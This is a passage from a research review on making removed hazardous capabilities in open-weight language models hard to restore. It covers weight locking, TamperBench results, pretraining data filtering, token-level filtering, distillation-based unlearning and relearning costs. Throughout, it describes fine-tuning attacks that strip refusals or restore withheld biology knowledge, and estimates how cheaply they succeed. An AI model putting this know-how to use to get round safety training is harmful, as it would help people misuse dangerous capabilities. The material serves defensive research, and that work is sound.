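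The theorem gives an amount of effort that is enough to undo the defence, and an easier way may exist. Rosati and colleagues think this is unlikely in general, but concede that SpecDef does not hide its cancelling layers. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that an informed attacker can detect and reverse all known tricks of this type with negligible effort.

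Both groups exclude attackers who can afford to train a new model or distil the published one. Distillation needs only the model's outputs, which SpecDef preserves, so it would yield a copy that trains normally. But if Lee and colleagues' small-scale results carry over, a copy distilled on harmless text would lack the removed knowledge, and the attacker would have to teach it the subject again. The theorem does not rule out defences that make training expensive in some way other than slowing convergence.

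### Making gradients expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, propose such a defence, which exploits the fact that training a model takes more memory than running it. A computer that is only answering a prompt can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. In training, it has to keep them to calculate the gradients, which determine how to change each weight. A very deep and thin network therefore needs fairly little memory to run but a lot to train.

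Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces the feed-forward block in each layer of a transformer with a chain of about 140 thin layers. Each link in the chain computes:

h_next = h + a × U × σ(V × norm(h))

The vector h holds d numbers. V reduces them to r numbers, σ is a simple non-linear function, U expands the result back to d, and a is a learned scale. Each link has only about 2dr weights, so the chain is no bigger than the block it replaces. Training, however, requires storing at least about d numbers at every link. This multiplies the memory for the block's activations by roughly d/r, which is 32 for a model with d = 1,024 and r = 32. The attacker can save memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them, but that raises the arithmetic from about six operations per parameter per token to eight.

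The developer first trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. By the 6ND rule, that is about 1% of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 140 billion tokens, as Sakamoto and colleagues did for some of their other tests. The loss of quality is a bigger drawback. MMLU scores fell from 40.3% to 36.8% at 0.6 billion parameters and from 73.0% to 58.1% at 8 billion. Sakamoto and colleagues blame the loss on a training budget that did not grow with the model and on training text unlike Qwen's. They expect a company that locks its own model to do better. The models they pretrained themselves lost less on most tests, but those models scored near chance on MMLU from the start, so their scores there had little room to fall.

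Sakamoto and colleagues give a range for the extra compute an attacker would need. They fine-tuned the locked 0.6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text, and it took 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the ordinary model took to reach the same loss. Counting recomputed activations, the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic, and 109 times as much chip time with unoptimised code. A competent attacker would probably need something between those two multiples. On a dataset of unsafe answers, an 8-billion-parameter model needed only about twice as many tokens when locked, and its best result took about 17 times as long. None of these figures measures the restoration of an unlearned subject.

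An attacker can also convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. This costs about as much as locking it did, or more if the attacker has no text resembling the original training data. But the attacker has to do this only once, and can then fine-tune the converted model for any number of purposes or publish it.

### Tests by someone other than the inventors

Most of the figures above come from the people who designed the defence. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in tests by other teams is several hundred steps.

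TamperBench tests models and defences against the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can look successful when it has only broken the model so that it agrees to everything.

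All 21 models failed, each with a worst score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, and the rest from wrong answers.

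The team then rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Tuning two of the defences more carefully helped only against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against that attack, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Every defended model still scored 0.82 or more against the full-strength version. A defence that works well against a careless user can therefore still fail against someone who tries 40 settings.

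TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing, so it provides only indirect evidence about removed knowledge. Most of its models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, although models with 32 and 70 billion were just as vulnerable in smaller trials. It does not cover DLR-Lock or PATCHER, which appeared later.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

Suppose an attack takes three GPU-hours, or $12 at $4 per GPU-hour. A defence that multiplies the cost by ten raises it to $120, and a hundredfold increase raises it to $1,200, which pays for about a day and a half on eight rented GPUs. The quickest relearning attacks need about four seconds of computing, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to less than seven minutes.

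That is enough to prevent accidents and put off some casual users, but it would hardly hinder a professional team, which could then publish the modified copy. The multiplier also stops mattering once the attack costs more than removing the defence. If converting the locked Qwen3-0.6B back needs as much arithmetic as locking it did, it would take about 4.3 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would cost about $170, far below the $1,200 implied by the hundredfold figure.

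Defences that impede all fine-tuning also put most of the cost on legitimate users. If a thousand companies each ran a harmless three-hour job on a model locked so that fine-tuning cost a hundred times as much, they would pay about $1.2 million in total, while an attacker would pay about $1,200. Training against simulated attacks is more selective. Tamirisa and colleagues' model could still learn economics, where its score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose by only two points.

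The same multiplier would matter far more if restoration were already expensive. An attack that needed 3,000 GPU-hours would go from $12,000 to $1.2 million, which few attackers could afford. Hardening therefore makes most sense when the removal is already expensive to reverse, and removal by unlearning is not.

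## Is a capability harder to restore if the model never learned it?

Unlearning takes little training to reverse because most of the knowledge stays in the weights. If a developer instead keeps a subject out of the training data altogether, an attacker has to teach the model that subject from scratch. In the best-documented test, by O'Brien and colleagues, 10,000 steps of training on biothreat papers restored only part of the missing knowledge. Nobody knows how much training a full restoration would have taken, but other experiments suggest that it depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer filters the data.

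### Keeping biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data in two stages, first with a keyword search and then with a classifier. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to ModernBERT, a small text classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to recognise hazardous biology. The keyword search needs no GPUs and cleared about 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents, so the classifier read only the remaining 8%.

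In a test on scientific papers and web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The team therefore tried two filters. The strong filter discarded every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the last 50 billion, a higher-quality mixture with more science. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Those trained on filtered data repeated a little text to reach that total.

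| Filter | WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | WMDP-Bio with the options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, both filtered models scored near chance, and neither lost much on the general tests. To check whether the filtered models only lacked practice with exams, the team fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, screened to remove the hazardous subject. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained.

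The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology. The team stopped training it once its score passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. On the version without guessable questions, it scored 43%, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a model that people would want to use.

For the fine-tuning attack described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues used all 24,453 papers in Li and colleagues' collection, which was close to ideal material because it includes papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. Two of the four runs trained every weight and two trained adapters. Scores rose but were still below the unfiltered model's after about 10,000 steps. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best defences applied after pretraining.

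A rough estimate suggests that the papers were not enough because they contained far less text on the subject than the unfiltered model was trained on. When the team set the classifier to flag only documents that it rated more likely than not to be on the subject, it flagged 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. If these were of average length, they contained some 4.7 billion tokens, about 30 times the attacker's 150 million or so unique tokens.

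Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing false biology into the last phase of training. This slowed the fine-tuning attack slightly on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. They suspect that the fabricated papers made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models was more useful. It made them more resistant to attacks through the prompt or the activations, though it did little to slow fine-tuning.

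In the study, the attacks taught the filtered models some of the subject, and the models could also use hazardous material included in the prompt. The public account went further than these results. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, co-author Stephen Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

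### What each side paid

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail to compare the two sides' spending. The prices below assume $4 per GPU-hour.

| | Training the model | Filtering | One attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.1 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Share of training operations | 100% | 0.83% | 0.055% |
| GPU-hours | 15,632 | 2,880 | 34 |
| Price | $62,500 | $11,500 | $136 |

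The filtering column is for the version that used the most compute, which ran the classifier in both phases of training. The weak filter took 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.61% of training. The attack's figure is higher than the earlier estimate of 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations because it is based on about 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of six. The team's training runs used that higher rate, and applying it to the attack makes the shares comparable.

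The developer used about 15 times as many operations as the attacker. It used about 85 times as many GPU-hours, because the filtering run occupied 80 chips for a day and a half. Those chips were probably idle much of the time, since the keyword search runs on ordinary processors and the classifier is small. A developer with a similar set-up should therefore expect to need more chip time than the 0.83% figure implies. However, about 70% of the filter's operations went into preparing labelled examples and training the classifier, and a developer can reuse that work for the next model.

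None of these ratios gives the price of restoration, because the attacker paid $136 and didn't get the capability back. For this method of attack, all the experiment establishes is that full restoration costs more than $136 in computing. The ceiling is about $62,500, since anyone with that much to spend could train an unfiltered copy. The real figure could be anywhere in between, and the ceiling is about 460 times the floor. (In practice nobody would pay either sum to restore this particular model, because Llama 3.1 8B knows more biology and is free.)

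Even the floor applies only to the attack that the team ran. The restoration cost R is the price of the cheapest attack that works:

R = min C(a), over all attacks a that restore the capability

If attack a fails, its cost C(a) is higher than the budget the developer tested, but another attack could still succeed for less. O'Brien and colleagues say that different attacks would likely restore more of the capability in their models. In their experiments with false biology, raising the learning rate gradually at the start made the attacks slightly more successful. Their main attack also used only scientific papers, and a model might learn more per token from questions and answers.

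The measured recovery also depends on the test. One of the team's attacks adjusted the model's activations, using 32 sample questions and no biology texts, and it was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. It did not work when the options were hidden, so the team suspects that it taught the models to exploit clues in the answers. Some of the recovery in a multiple-choice score may therefore not reflect restored knowledge of biology. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues say the study's main limitation is its narrow range of models and settings.

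### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A developer who filters whole documents must either discard a long news report on a war because it includes two sentences about a disease outbreak, or keep those sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to leave neighbouring subjects, such as biology, intact.

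Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. To get labelled examples, they used a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They chose about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. They trained the classifier, a smaller network, on these examples and used it to label the training data. They then tested two methods in pretraining. In loss masking, they ignored the medical tokens when calculating how to change the weights. In removal, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never received them as input.

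They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. The models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the 7,000 figure presumably comes from extending the trend below the smallest unfiltered model, and it is less certain than the 30.

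Other tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in unrelated subjects held up, but the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. Token filtering also made correct answers at least ten times rarer when the models answered common health questions in their own words.

The 7,000 figure measures how little medicine the model knows, not how hard that knowledge is to restore. An attacker can train the model on medicine alone, which teaches it far more efficiently than general pretraining does. Rathi and Radford measured restoration separately. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model, and compared the number of tokens this took with the number needed after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. At 1.8 billion parameters, fine-tuning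 took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' tenfold advantage for filtering documents. The two teams used different subjects, tests, unlearning methods and filters. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately discarded more than necessary, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against those discarded needlessly. Medicine is also a much larger subject than hazardous virology, so more of it may get past a filter. Whatever the reason, readers can infer little about how hard a capability is to restore from a developer's statement that it filtered the training data, unless the developer also reports how much of the subject was left.

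A factor of 13 is also less impressive when relearning after unlearning takes seconds or minutes. This attack brought the filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level, which the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models did not do.

The developer's cost depends mainly on the size of the classifier relative to the model. A classifier needs only the forward pass, a third of the arithmetic of training per parameter, so labelling every token costs this share of the training compute:

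share = n / (3 × N)

N is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number in the classifier. Rathi and Radford's classifier joins two networks of 224 million parameters each, one processing text forwards and the other backwards. By this formula, labelling takes about 8% as much compute as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but 0.15% as much as training one with 100 billion parameters. Training the classifier takes additional compute, but is done only once.

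Filtering might also make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, because the model knows nothing about it. Rathi and Radford found that this depended on the kind of filter. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with whole medical documents removed declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

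### How much can a filter miss?

Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to test how much labeling errors matter. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase did less additional damage. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, including a lot of harmless text, and large models in particular can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains. But every model they tested lost some general ability as the filter removed more text.

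This sensitivity may explain the main negative result on filtering, reported in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI screened the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that did about equally well on general tests but was trained without the same cut. After training both models not to refuse, they expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two performed about equally well.

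Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. They add that attackers might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. Both conclusions rest on a comparison of two models that may differ in other ways, and the comparison provides little evidence about a thorough filter. Facts recur across documents, so a model trained on half of the biology texts can probably learn most of what the other half contains. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, by contrast, missed only about 2% of the relevant documents in their test.

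Rathi and Radford group *Deep Ignorance* with a 2025 study by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that good document filtering is effective and robust. The Anthropic study trained a classifier to find and remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi also works at Anthropic, so this assessment is not independent, but the study supports the view that OpenAI's result reflects incomplete filtering rather than a general failure of the method.

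### Removing a subject from a finished model

Developers have to filter the data before pretraining. A developer that already has a finished model would have to find the unwanted text among trillions of tokens and then train the model again. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the proof of concept mentioned earlier to test a way to avoid labelling all that text and save some of the retraining.

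Researchers started with two models of 100 million parameters, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both English and Korean text. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster because its weights still held Korean. A third model, trained from random starting weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This is some of the clearest evidence that behavioural tests cannot show how hard a capability is to restore.

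The experiment suggests that a developer could first suppress the subject with ordinary unlearning, then train a new model to imitate the unlearned one. This requires only enough labelled text for the unlearning step, which was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in these experiments, and the unlearned model in effect filters what the new model learns.

To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

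θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here θ is the model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the original weights the damage wipes out. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1, the weights are entirely random. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned model from before the damage. Higher values of α made the removed skill harder to relearn, but the repair also took longer.

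At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The attacks lasted up to 500 steps, and Lee and colleagues counted the most successful of several learning rates. They estimated that the method takes 60–80% as much training as retraining from scratch, measured in training steps. But each step also requires running the unlearned model to produce the outputs for imitation, which adds roughly two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. With these operations included, the method uses about 80–107% of the compute of retraining, so it may mainly save labelling rather than compute.

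The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version, with α at 0.25, to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed relearning on WMDP-Bio and WMDP's cybersecurity section across seven kinds of attack. But the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some rival methods balanced resistance and usefulness about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute these shortcomings to the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. They expect a developer with more compute and the original data to do better, but did not test this.

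The economics are much better for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run. Unlearning the subject in the large model first adds little more than the cost of ordinary unlearning. The subject could then be far harder to restore in the small model than in the large one, provided that the unlearned model's outputs do not reveal it.

### Giving the subject its own weights

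Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) deals with labelling errors in another way. The developer lets the model learn the unwanted subject but reserves certain weights for it. When training text is labelled as covering that subject, the training program blocks updates that would store it in other weights. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights, which ideally removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

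Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The original method blocks the training signal as it passes through some of the layers. The new one, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to the weights and can do so in every layer, which keeps more of the subject out of the other weights and does less harm to general performance. The team trained a model on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and compared masking with two data filters. One filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, and the other also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, the model trained with masking was worse at biology than the models trained on filtered data.

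Both versions of gradient routing also removed more than filtering did when some of the labels were wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, the article can affect any of the model's weights. With routing, a model that already handles biology in the reserved weights may use them for the unlabelled article too, so deleting those weights also removes what the model learned from it. Rathi and Radford say the approach could in principle have this advantage. Wikipedia's articles are neatly categorised, which makes it an easier test than the open web.

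The developer still has to choose the subject before pretraining, and it spends compute training weights that it will later remove from the published model. But a single training run produces both a complete model that the developer can keep on its own servers and one without the subject that it can publish.

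## Does restoration get cheaper as models improve?

An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing subject, and present evidence suggests that models with greater general capability need less data to learn what their developers withheld. The compute required does not fall in the same way, because larger models use more compute per token, but it has been small in every published test.

Most of the evidence comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models on games of chess and Othello, written codes for molecules, nested brackets and web text, and withheld particular skills from each kind of model.

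### Withholding one skill

In chess, the withheld skill was answering check, an attack on the king that a player must deal with immediately. A chess model reads a game as a sequence of moves and learns to predict the next one. The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions. The researchers kept the replies to check in the text but excluded some or all of them from the training loss, so the model saw the excluded moves but was not trained to predict them.

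A model that is better at chess in general will also handle check better, whatever its training included. To separate the effect of general ability from that of training content, Marosi and Antal compared models at equal background loss, which is the average prediction error on everything except the withheld skill. They added up the probability a model assigns to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack, and defined competence as the legal replies' share of that total.

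They then put the withheld moves back into the loss at various points in training and counted the tokens the model needed to reach a fixed level. The relearning cost is this count divided by the number of tokens a model of the same size needed to reach that level from random weights.

When a 9.7-million-parameter chess model trained on only 10% of the replies to check, its background loss had to fall 0.40 nats (the unit of the −log p loss) further before its competence reached 70% than if it had trained on all of them. Dropping an equal number of random moves caused no delay. Discarding whole games that contained a check, which is closer to what a developer's filter does, caused 78–87% as much delay as dropping the same share of replies from the loss.

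### How far behind does a filter leave a model?

The delay follows a simple relation. The odds of a legal reply are p/(1 − p), where p is the competence at one position, and the natural logarithm of the odds is measured in logits. Withholding examples changes the log odds by:

ln((f + t) / (1 + t))

Here f is the fraction of examples kept, and t is how much the model learns about the skill from the rest of the corpus, divided by how much it learns from the skill's own examples.

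The derivation treats the model's prediction as a weighted average of the training moves made in similar positions. The skill's own examples enter with weight f and everything else with weight t. Replies to check in real games are always legal, so only the rest of the corpus puts any probability on illegal ones. It follows that the odds of a legal reply rise in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1, and dividing by the odds at f = 1 gives the formula. To find t, the researchers compared a model that trained on none of the examples with one that trained on all of them:

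t / (1 + t) = odds(f = 0) / odds(f = 1)

Suppose a fully taught model gives legal replies a 90% share in some position, or odds of 9 to 1, and a filter keeps 10% of the examples. Early in training, t was about 0.15 in the chess models. The formula gives ln(0.25/1.15), or −1.53 logits, which multiplies the odds by 0.217. They fall to 1.96 to 1, a competence of 66%. Later in training t was about 0.015, and the same filter would bring the 90% down to about 50%. If the filter kept nothing, competence would be 54% in the early case and 12% in the later one. (These figures are for a single position. Across a whole test set, the average log odds move only about 0.6 times as far, because positions differ in difficulty.)

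The fall in t explains why filtering seems to work better on better models. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the fully taught models improved on the answering check much faster than the never-taught ones, so the gap widened. Among models with the same background loss, t showed no trend with size.

Without being fitted to the filtered models, the formula predicted the shift in 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.04 logits. For knowledge of national capitals in 7-billion-parameter models, the error was 0.14 logits. For six other skills, the errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7 logits and the formula needed extra fitted parameters, so the exact formula has good support for only two skills. The delay itself was more predictable. Measurements on models with up to 1 billion parameters predicted the delays for six skills at 7 billion with an average error of 0.058 nats.

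### What it costs to return the data

A model can pick up most of a skill it was never taught and still fail at it. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move the player made above all other legal replies 65–68% of the time. Fully taught models did so 68–71% of the time, and picking the most common legal move would have scored about 40%. The models trained without checks mostly lacked the rule that a player has to answer a check. A 64-million-parameter model that had received replies to check as input but was never trained on them put about half its probability on moves that left the check unanswered. After the replies were restored to its training, a million tokens of training moved a third of the probability away from those moves.

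That helps explain the low relearning costs, which the table gives for the most advanced version of each model.

| Withheld skill | Parameters | Level to reach | Tokens, compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering check | 9.7 million to 431 million | 60% probability on legal moves | 0.10–0.78% |
| National capitals | 7 billion | 20% probability on the right answer | 1.1% and 1.8% (two runs) |
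| Rust, a programming language | 7 billion | Half the gap to an unfiltered model | 2.1% |
| Rust | 7 billion | Nine tenths of the gap | 13% |

The chess figures leave out 50 preparatory steps, which rebuilt the training software's internal state without using any of the withheld moves. Including them raises the figures to 3.1–7.5%. The two runs for capitals took 17.6 million and 29.9 million tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is half an hour to an hour on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about $2 to $3.50 at $4 per GPU-hour.

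Versions of the same models from earlier in training needed many more tokens to learn the capitals. When the capitals returned somewhat earlier in training, the models needed 11–22% as many tokens as training from scratch. When they returned at any of the three earliest points, the models did not reach the target level within 592 million tokens.

The Rust result is harder to interpret because the filter let through 3% of the Rust text, so the model had already trained on about 259,000 tokens of it before the rest was added back. Including those tokens, it had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when half the gap closed. However, 11 of 12 smaller models that had trained on no Rust, Chinese or astronomy text also closed half their gaps with only 1.9–7.5% of the from-scratch tokens.

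That gap was in predicting Rust terms. The ability to write working Rust came back far more slowly. Before restoration, 18% of the filtered model's attempts at short programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Half of the gap in predicting terms closed after 9.4 million tokens, but the compile rate was still only 20% after 126 million and reached 37% after 500 million. Measuring restoration by term prediction alone would have underestimated the number of tokens needed more than tenfold, and a multiple-choice biology test might mislead in the same way.

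### Is the saving specific to the withheld skill?

Marosi and Antal tested whether a well-trained model learns any new task quickly. They made a false rule for chess by shuffling the labels of the moves, which replaced each correct reply to check with a different, fixed move. Models starting from random weights learned the true and false rules equally fast, to within 6%. Partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. The most advanced 7-billion-parameter model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn capitals assigned to the wrong countries as to learn the correct ones, compared with 1.3 times for a model trained from scratch.

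The most advanced 9.7-million-parameter chess model learned the true rule with 0.79% of the tokens that training from scratch required, and the false rule with about 10%, or 12.7 times as many as the true one. General training therefore reduced the tokens needed to learn even a nonsense rule by a factor of about ten, and knowledge of real chess reduced those needed for the true rule by roughly another factor of 13.

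The researchers could predict the cost from how far a normally taught model had got. They took a model of the same size and background loss that had trained on the skill all along, and measured how many logits it was past the target level. They call this distance the surplus. In chess and web text, each logit of surplus cut the relearning cost about tenfold. For molecules the factor was about four. One line fitted to all three gives:

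cost = 10^(−0.53 − 0.97 × s)

Here s is the surplus, and the result is a fraction of the from-scratch tokens. Suppose the target is 20% competence. If a normally taught model scores 20%, the surplus is zero and the never-taught model needs about 30% of the from-scratch tokens. If the normally taught model scores 40%, the surplus is about one logit and the never-taught model needs 3%. With a surplus of two logits, it needs 0.3%. Individual results typically differed from the line by a factor of about two.

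The never-taught model's own score was a poor predictor of relearning. Among models whose scores had barely risen above the typical never-taught level, the surplus was right 85% of the time about which of two models would relearn with less training, while the score was right 53% of the time, close to chance. One molecule model gave the correct symbol for closing a ring a probability of 0.0004, but two training steps after the data returned, the probability was 0.36. A filtered model's failure on a test therefore gives little indication of how much training would reverse it.

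### Never taught, or made to forget?

A skill was still much harder to train into a model that had never learned it than into one that had learned and then lost it. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that were never taught to answer check with models that had learned to do so and then lost the skill. Some had lost it through further training without those moves, others through gradient ascent or a method like RMU. When both kinds of model started from the same score, the never-taught ones needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target.

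The difference was larger when only 10% of the withheld moves were returned. Never-taught models reached the target in 5 of 13 cases, and the others in 51 of 52, though half of those had already reached it before the moves were returned. Some of the unlearned models hardly needed the moves. After gradient ascent, 12 steps of ordinary chess training with no replies to check restored competence to between 81% and 91%, while the never-taught models changed by less than three percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text.

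Results for other skills were less uniform. For molecules, never-taught models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as unlearned models. For English grammar (matching verbs to singular and plural subjects), they needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, probably because unlearning had not reduced the skill to the never-taught level.

Filtering can lose part of this advantage if a little material gets through. Small chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check later needed only a quarter as much training as models that had trained on none.

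### Why better filtering and cheaper relearning go together

Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical content out of pretraining data, reported two trends that seem to conflict: filtering caused a greater compute slowdown for larger models, but larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to regain the medical capability.

The two trends measure different things. The slowdown grows because it compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that keeps improving at medicine. Relearning depends on how quickly the filtered model can learn from medical text once it gets some, and general progress speeds that up. Both effects appear in the chess models. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the gap between never-taught and fully taught models grew by 1.39 logits. Over roughly the second half of that range, the tokens a 9.7-million-parameter model needed for relearning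 fell from 24% to 0.8% of the number needed to train from scratch.

An attack's size as a share of pretraining can also fall even if it takes just as many tokens, because developers usually train larger models on more text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the pretraining data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The smallest model needed 130,000 tokens and the largest 100,000, a drop of about a quarter. The share fell twelvefold, mostly because the largest model had about nine times as much pretraining text.

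Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Every model trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so a larger corpus could not shrink the share. Undoing the filtering took about 0.3 to 0.4 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸, or $47 to $79, at 3 billion. The comparison below applies the 6ND rule, which converts these figures to tokens, to all three studies.

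| Study | Parameters, smaller to larger model | Share of pretraining tokens | Tokens | Increase in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marosi and Antal, check | 9.7 million to 64 million | 0.15% to 0.04% | 0.93 million to 0.27 million | 2 times |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 0.006% to 0.0005% | 0.13 million to 0.10 million | 7 times |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 150 million to 3 billion | 0.1–0.2% to 0.2–0.4% | 0.3–0.5 billion to 0.8–1.3 billion | 32 to 83 times |

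In all three, the larger model took more compute to restore, even where it needed less data. A model ten times the size costs about ten times as much per token, so it has to gain roughly a logit of surplus before the attack becomes cheaper. The extra cost is unlikely to deter attackers, since the most expensive of these attacks cost less than $80. If attackers are limited mainly by the supply of suitable text, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, the number of tokens matters more than the price of processing them.

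The studies also set different targets, which may explain much of their disagreement over tokens. For the protein and medical models, the attacker had to match an unfiltered model of the same size, so the target rose with model size. In the chess tests, the target stayed fixed. A fixed target seems closer to what matters for misuse, because once a model knows enough to help someone, it makes little difference that an unfiltered version would have known more.

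An attacker might not have to retrain each new version of a model. Marosi and Antal recorded how the weights changed when a chess model relearned to respond to check, then added the same change to later versions from the same training run. This raised the probability assigned to legal moves from 33–37% to 61–62% without further training. The change did not help a model that had started from different random weights.

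### Making relearning harder as models grow

Glarou and Jaggi also reversed the trend in tokens, at least in small models. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then took one gradient ascent step on the most clearly medical of them after every 50 ordinary training steps. This adds about 2% to pretraining compute and needs 33–50% more memory.

With this treatment, the number of tokens needed to catch up with an unfiltered model rose from 390,000 at 113 million parameters to 2.09 million at 1.03 billion. The largest model needed 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, while applying RMU to a filtered model after pretraining multiplied that number by only 1.5. General performance barely fell, although the models became somewhat worse at biology.

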